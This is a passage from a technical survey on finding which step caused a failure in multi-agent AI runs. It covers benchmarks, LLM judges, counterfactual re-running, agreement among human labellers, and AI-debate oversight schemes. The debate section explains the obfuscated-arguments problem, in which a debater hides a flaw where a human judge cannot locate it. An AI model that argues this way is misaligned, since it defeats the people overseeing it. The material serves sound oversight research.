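*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) also scores steps without asking a model for a verdict. It compares how likely an action is under a model trained with reinforcement learning, π, and under the same model before that training, π₀. The score is β log(π/π₀), where β is a constant from the training, and it is low for actions that the training made less likely. On Who&When, the score's accuracy is close to that of a method trained specifically for the task.

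### Newer benchmarks

Some of the failures in Who&When may be impossible to diagnose from its logs, which contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) estimates that, for this reason, developers cannot reliably find the fault in at least 21% of Who&When cases. The paper introduced TraceElephant, which records both inputs and outputs. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), using these full records improved results by up to 76.5%. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues removed the agents' inputs to match the logs in Who&When, so their table doesn't show this benefit.

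Uncertain labels in Who&When also make judges harder to evaluate. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the long logs and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the others, so a single average understates how well it does when the fault is clear. One remedy is to accept several answers, as *RecordRoute* (2026) does by scoring a diagnosis against a set of acceptable steps and agents. Deng and colleagues likewise note that some logs in a successor to Who&When have more than one acceptable answer.

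That successor, *Who&When Pro*, doesn't rely on people to judge where the fault lies. Its developers replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, insert one error, and let the agents continue. According to *ReCast*, they keep only the runs that then fail. The result is 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, some of which work with images or video. Agents sometimes recover from an inserted error. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which inserts errors into agents that search for documents, excludes those runs because they leave no failure to explain.

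A judge may easily spot an inserted error without checking whether the step is correct. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 inserted and 55 natural failures, in which a judge reads a growing log and has to flag an error at the right step. GPT-4.1 did so in 82 of the 163 cases. A simple program that weights the words in each step and ignores earlier steps also succeeded in 82. The program cannot detect that a step contradicts an earlier one, so it must be responding to wording or subject matter.

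The word-counting program and GPT-4.1 got only 36 of the same cases right. The program did better on the inserted errors and GPT-4.1 on the natural ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from 2026, reached 60.7% overall, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4.1, but its whole advantage was on inserted errors. Both models found 54.5% of the natural failures. *Who&When Pro* and the training data in *AgenTracer* also rely on inserted errors, so they may have the same weakness. The same word-counting test would be easy to run on them.

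### Re-running from a corrected step

A more direct way to test a suspected step is to correct it, let the agents continue, and see whether they succeed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that only this test is adequate, because reading a finished log cannot separate what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. Most methods don't run the test. FALAT and Liao and colleagues' method both end by having a model predict whether a correction would have rescued the run, without testing the prediction.

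Ma and colleagues carry out this experiment with a system called DoVer, which cuts a log into *trials*, each starting where the agents made a new plan. For each trial, a model selects a suspected step and rewrites the plan or the instruction given there. The agents then continue from that point, three times for each correction. Ma and colleagues count a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs but make little progress. In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to an agent not finding a file that the agent had already opened, so telling it to open the file changed nothing.

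| Tasks | Corrections tried | Runs that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On a set of mathematics problems, 49% of the runs succeeded. The large share of inconclusive results is mainly due to agents that didn't follow the correction. One was told to jump to the bottom of a web page, but had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen. Re-running, used as an oracle, therefore returns "don't know" for most questions about the harder tasks. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent a scrolling tool and fixed how it read PDF files, three of the inconclusive cases became solvable.

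Each answer also takes a lot of computation. The 99 corrections for 25 failures on the GAIA tasks from Who&When took 297 runs, about twelve per failure. Testing every step of a 52-step log three times would take 156 runs.

Chance is the larger problem, because a run can succeed without help from the correction. Ma and colleagues reran their 57 Who&When tasks from the start, and five succeeded, although all had originally failed. Suppose a correction is confirmed when at least two of three runs succeed. If agents would succeed 20% of the time from some point with a useless correction, that correction would be confirmed 10% of the time. With four useless corrections per failure, the chance of confirming at least one is 36%. The rule also misses real faults, since a correction that raises the success rate to 50% passes only half the time. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance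 of detecting the difference, distinguishing 20% from 50% takes about 39 runs with the correction and 39 without it.

The automatic labels in *AgenTracer* can have the same error, because the search starts at the first step and stops at the first re-run that succeeds. If every re-run had a 9% chance of succeeding regardless of which step was corrected, a search that had to pass 15 harmless steps before reaching the faulty one would stop too early about three-quarters of the time.

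*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for chance by resampling a step under the agent's own random behaviour and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its evidence comes from synthetic examples in which the true cause is known. Averaging more runs can cancel random variation, but it can't correct a difference from the original run that shifts every re-run in the same direction, such as a change to a website. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which re-runs coding agents to produce training signals, replaced some replayed results with results from other runs. Performance declined gradually, and a second sample recovered only about half a point.

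Oh and colleagues point out that many runs can't be repeated because they include irreversible actions. Repeating even a harmless run requires a system that saves its state at every step. For this reason, Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published Who&When logs and had to produce new failures.

A successful re-run also shows only that a new instruction helped, whereas Shapiro asked whether the original result was correct. An instruction that contains a useful hint, for example, can help even if the old step was faultless. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses by whether the replayed run succeeds, and acknowledges that an effective intervention need not be at the earliest cause. Re-running also requires someone to supply a correction, whereas an oracle only has to say that a result is wrong.

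### What a direct test would need

A direct test of algorithmic debugging on agents would turn each log into a tree of subresults and ask a model whether one node at a time is correct, showing it only that node's inputs and result. After each answer, the debugger would discard part of the tree by Shapiro's rules. Researchers would measure both how many nodes the model judged correctly and how often the search found the faulty node, because a failed search could be due to a mistaken answer or a badly built tree. For comparison, the same model would look for the fault by reading the whole log at once, using a similar amount of compute.

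Nobody appears to have published such a test. Qiu and colleagues use a language model as Shapiro's oracle, but on the proof tree of a program, which they contrast with a "free-form conversation". Wang and colleagues come closest with agents. Their model checks subtasks against its substitute specifications, then searches inside the ones that fail. The comparisons by Rafi and Liao and colleagues score only the agent and step that their model finally names, not how often it judged a subtask correctly. *Fine-MFA* (2026) tests five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 270 failed runs of agents that operate robots or graphical interfaces. It gives the models the whole log in one request and also lets them look up individual records and images. The models choose what to look at, and no answer rules out any part of the run.

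Researchers could build a test from existing datasets. *Who&When Pro* has thousands of runs with a fault at a known step, and TraceElephant records what each agent received, which the oracle needs to judge a result. The logs would have to be relabeled, because the current labels mark the decisive error, and a session that correctly ended at a buggy node would count as a failure if the decisive error was at a different step.

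The oracle wouldn't have to be perfect to beat current methods. A tree of 52 nodes that splits evenly takes about six questions. If mistakes are independent and a single one makes the search fail, an oracle that is right 83% of the time would match the 32.8% that Liao and colleagues report for the long logs, and one that is right 89% of the time would find the fault in half of them. But agents often make many tool calls side by side under one parent, and such flat trees take more questions. With twelve questions, the oracle would need to be right 91% of the time to match the 32.8%.

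## People as judges of agent steps

Most accuracy figures for automatic judges of agent logs measure how often the judge agrees with people. People would also have to answer any questions that a model could not. Both uses of human judgment depend on how reliably people can judge an agent's steps and how long they take.

### What a person needs

Labelling a decisive error takes more work than judging a single subresult, such as "invoice C in euros = 920" in the invoice run, because the labeller has to find all the serious mistakes and decide which one caused the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), Qi, Yin and colleagues had three people mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, and only one in each run was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the others, but a labeller can dismiss a repaired mistake only after reading far enough to find the repair. Another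 7% were never repaired but affected nothing, such as a miscount of search results that no later step used.

Some of the evidence may lie outside the log. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled the errors in 148 agent logs without checking facts against outside sources, which they said would have taken longer. If the rate tool in the invoice run had returned a wrong rate, a labeller working this way would probably have accepted it.

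Even so, the work is slow. Zhang and colleagues report that three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 Who&When logs, about 27 minutes per log. TRAIL's annotators took 30 to 40 minutes per log and were paid $12.66 for it, and four rounds of checking raised the total to nearly two hours. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MP-Bench, a dataset of 289 logs in which three experts judged every step. An expert needed 31 minutes for the longer kind of log, which averages 33 steps, and 14 minutes for the shorter kind, which averages eight, or roughly one to two minutes per step. The whole dataset took 346 hours.

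### How often labellers agree

The table compares five datasets, including TraceElephant (from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*) and TrajErrBench (built by Qi and colleagues). Kappa and alpha measure agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

| Dataset | Logs | Labellers | Agreement | How disputes ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | three experts | experts unsure of 15–30% of their labels | discussion until everyone was persuaded |
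| TRAIL | 148 | four annotators, then reviewers | reviewers changed 5–6% of spans | reviewers revised the labels |
| TraceElephant | 220 | three experts | alpha of 0.72 for the agent, 0.64 for the step | discussion until everyone agreed |
| MP-Bench | 289 | three experts per log | all three blamed 16% of the suspect steps | all verdicts kept |
| TrajErrBench | 486 | three of 20 annotators per log | kappa of 0.91 for tool-use logs, 0.67 for coding logs | majority vote |

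TRAIL's reviewers checked existing labels, which is a weaker test of agreement than having two people label a log separately. Deshpande and colleagues interpret the small number of changes as high agreement, but only 29% of spans contain an error, so the number of changed spans is nearly a fifth of the number with errors.

The kappa of 0.67 for coding logs was calculated without the hardest cases. Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding logs and dropped 24 in which no two annotators chose the same step. In the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time, which implies that all three chose the same step in half of the logs and only two did in the other half. All three therefore agreed in only 43 of the original 110 logs.

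MP-Bench shows the most disagreement. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed for a failure, all three blamed 16%, two blamed 28% and only one blamed 56%. When one expert blamed a step, each of the other two therefore had a 48% chance of blaming it too. In and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different but reasonable ideas about how the agents should have worked. For example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts that they start by writing code. Oversights may also explain some of it, since someone who judges 33 steps in half an hour can easily miss a mistake.

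The label can also change with the definition of the fault. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 4, and a fact-checking agent approves it at step 6. Zhang and colleagues would choose step 4, because correcting it would have prevented the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* chooses step 6, because the run could still have recovered until the checker missed the error.

Labels can be inconsistent even within one log. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a TRAIL log in which a model repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The labels place the fault in the tool's span in steps 4 and 5, but in the model's span in steps 6 and 7. Under Shapiro's definition, the tool's node is valid because the tool correctly returned an error for the input it received, so the fault is in the model's call.

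People also find it harder to identify the kind of failure than the harm it causes. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labeled 50 unsafe runs. Their labels matched the final ones in 60% to 72% of runs for the kind of failure, and in 80% to 88% for the resulting harm.

### What disagreement means for accuracy

Uncertain labels limit the score that even a perfect judge could get. If a fifth of the labels were arbitrary choices between two equally plausible steps, a perfect judge would match about 90% of all labels. The best methods match only about a third on the long Who&When logs, so this much uncertainty would explain only a small part of their errors. It matters more when comparing methods, because a lead of a few points may depend on who labelled the logs.

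In and colleagues go further and blame the benchmarks, not the models, for earlier findings that models do little better than chance. They had models rank suspect steps, and the rankings resembled the experts' combined ranking much more than random lists did. However, a model can score well on this measure by naming several plausible steps, so a good score doesn't show that it can pick the one to repair. TrajErrBench suggests that people still have an advantage. On the 86 coding logs, two annotators chose the same step 67% of the time, while the best automatic method matched the majority's choice 24% of the time. The annotators had more information, though, including details of the tests that the agent's code had failed.

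People who agree on which step caused a failure may still be wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested labels by restarting coding agents from just before and just after the labelled step, at least 16 times from each point. If the step caused the failure, agents restarted after it should succeed less often than agents restarted before it. The success rate did not fall for five of the ten human labels they tested this way.

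These labels may still be right. If an agent makes the same mistake in nearly every run, its chance of success is already low before the step, so the mistake hardly lowers it further. The test compares the step with what the agent usually does, whereas the definition of a decisive error compares it with a correct action.

### When people can check every step but not find the fault

In the examples so far, a person with enough time could judge any subresult. The *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, concerns arguments for which this isn't true. It arose in research on *AI debate*, a proposed way to train AI systems in which two of them argue about an answer and a person judges the debate. One debater divides its claim into smaller claims, the other chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the person can check. If the original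 claim is false, the second debater has to find a false claim at every level, just as a debugger follows invalid nodes down a tree.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Here is a small version, in which a debater claims that 8,633 is prime. The debater only needs to rule out divisors from 2 to 92, because 93 × 93 is larger than 8,633.

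```
8,633 is prime                               invalid
├─ no number from 2 to 46 divides it         valid
└─ no number from 47 to 92 divides it        invalid
   ├─ no number from 47 to 69 divides it     valid
   └─ no number from 70 to 92 divides it     invalid
      ├─ ...
      └─ 89 does not divide it               invalid: the buggy node
```

The Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding a divisor, so everyone can know that the root is invalid. A person can also check each inference, since two ranges without divisors combine into a larger range without divisors. Each claim at the bottom can be checked with one division. For 8,633, the person could try all 91 possible divisors. But if the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, no known method lets an ordinary computer decide in a reasonable time whether a large range contains a divisor. Both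 debaters then know that the argument contains an error, but neither can find it.

Algorithmic debugging is fast because the oracle can judge claims in the middle of the tree. If there are a million claims at the bottom and each node above them has two children, the oracle can find a false bottom-level claim in about 20 verdicts. A judge who can check only inferences and bottom-level claims may have to check all million.

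An agent's work can put a person in a similar position. Suppose an agent converts and totals 10,000 invoices, and the result differs from the amount in the company's accounts. A person can check any one conversion in a minute, but would have to redo 5,000 of them to judge the subtotal for the first half. This is possible but slow, and an independent record could make it quick. If the accounts also list monthly totals, and the tree groups the invoices by month, the person can judge each group by comparing its subtotal with the one in the accounts.

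### Estimating instead of deciding

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which no one has to find the false claim. A *prover* divides its claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* assigns probabilities to them, including the probability that they are true together. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the end, a person checks a claim directly. The prover's reward depends on how far off the estimates were, but it loses points if it gets the direction wrong.

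Suppose the prover's argument needs ten subclaims to be true, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance at all. If a person then checks a subclaim that the prover picked at random, and the prover says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

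0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw where neither side can find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, avoid losing to any dishonest prover, using only moderately more computation. The guarantee for an honest prover further assumes that, for nearly all questions, the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim that could come up. It also assumes that the prover's argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates have only a small effect on the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a constant.

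In one of their examples, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. An argument that needs all of its q subclaims is much less stable. Even if each subclaim has only a 1/q chance of being wrong, one of them may always be wrong, so ρ = q. A total of invoices is like this, because one wrong conversion makes the total wrong. The method saves work only when ρ is much smaller than q, so it would help little with such a calculation.

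The number of subclaims at each level, q, must also stay small, because the estimator's work grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), which exceeds ten billion for ten subclaims. The person must judge the last claim correctly, and training must lead the two systems to play the game well. In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

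Even if all the assumptions hold, the estimator can reject an argument without locating the flaw. That may be enough to train a system to give correct answers, but someone repairing a program or an agent still needs to find the faulty step.

### Dividing the questions between a model and a person

Algorithmic debuggers already accept "don't know" as an answer, which could be used to divide the work between a model and a person. The model could answer the questions that are easy for it and reply "don't know" to the rest. The debugger would then pass a skipped question to a person only if the search still depended on it. In the invoice run, the model could check the multiplications. The person might have to say whether the company uses the exchange rate on the invoice date or the payment date, because that rule may not be written down anywhere.

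A few such questions could make a large difference. Suppose a model must answer six questions and is right 90% of the time on average. It passes the two hardest to a person, who answers them correctly, and the model is right 95% of the time on the other four. If the model's mistakes are independent, the chance of a session without a mistake rises from 53% to 81%.

This works only if the model skips the questions it would get wrong. Disagreement among several models might signal which questions those are. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested this on product descriptions from online shops, which are much simpler to check than agent logs. A panel of 21 models judged whether the labels were correct, and a person then checked 400 of the verdicts. The person overturned 12 of the 300 divided verdicts and none of the 100 unanimous ones. The true error rate for unanimous verdicts could still be as high as 3%,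 because only 100 were checked.

Models that judge agents can agree with one another and still differ from people. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, and Astra gave the same answer three times in a row on 19 of 20 runs. Yet both models reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, while the human labeller reported one in only one run. Some of the reported mistakes may have been real ones that the agent later corrected. If they were not, a debugger that consulted a person only when these models disagreed would have missed most of the false reports. The person would also need to check a sample of the answers on which the models agree.

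### When a model's suggestions influence people

No controlled study appears to have measured how much a model's help improves or worsens people's judgements of agent steps. The closest evidence comes from datasets whose labellers had such help. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), the labellers used automatic verdicts on individual claims as a guide, then read each log step by step and discussed the ambiguous cases.

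Qi and colleagues gave their annotators suggestions from three models, which had also seen details of how each run failed. The final labels matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's suggestion in 77% of the tool-use logs and GPT-5.4's in 56% of the coding logs. Qi and colleagues point out that no single model consistently determined the labels. But annotators may have accepted a suggested label they would not have chosen themselves, and three people who see the same suggestions may agree because of them.

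When Gemini judged the tool-use logs without the details of the failure, it matched only 52.5% of the labels. The details may have improved its suggestions, or the annotators may have adopted some of its mistakes. A second group would have to label the same logs without suggestions to find out. Qi and colleagues later scored all three models, along with other judges, against these labels, which may have given the three models an advantage.

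*SynthAVE* contains a small sign of such influence. A second expert rechecked the 400 product labels without seeing the panel's votes or the first expert's answers, and disagreed with the first expert on five. In four of those five, only the first expert agreed with the panel. Four cases are too few to show that the panel misled the first expert.

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), the original labels for the type of failure in a set of GitHub reports agreed better with a language model's labels (a kappa of 0.81) than with those of a second person who had not seen the original labels (0.65). This shows that agreement with a model is no substitute for an independent human check, though it need not mean that the model influenced anyone. The paper accordingly treats agreement with the model only as supporting evidence.

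A debugger can reduce the risk by asking the person before showing them the model's answer. If the debugger sends the person only the questions that the model skipped, there is no answer to show.
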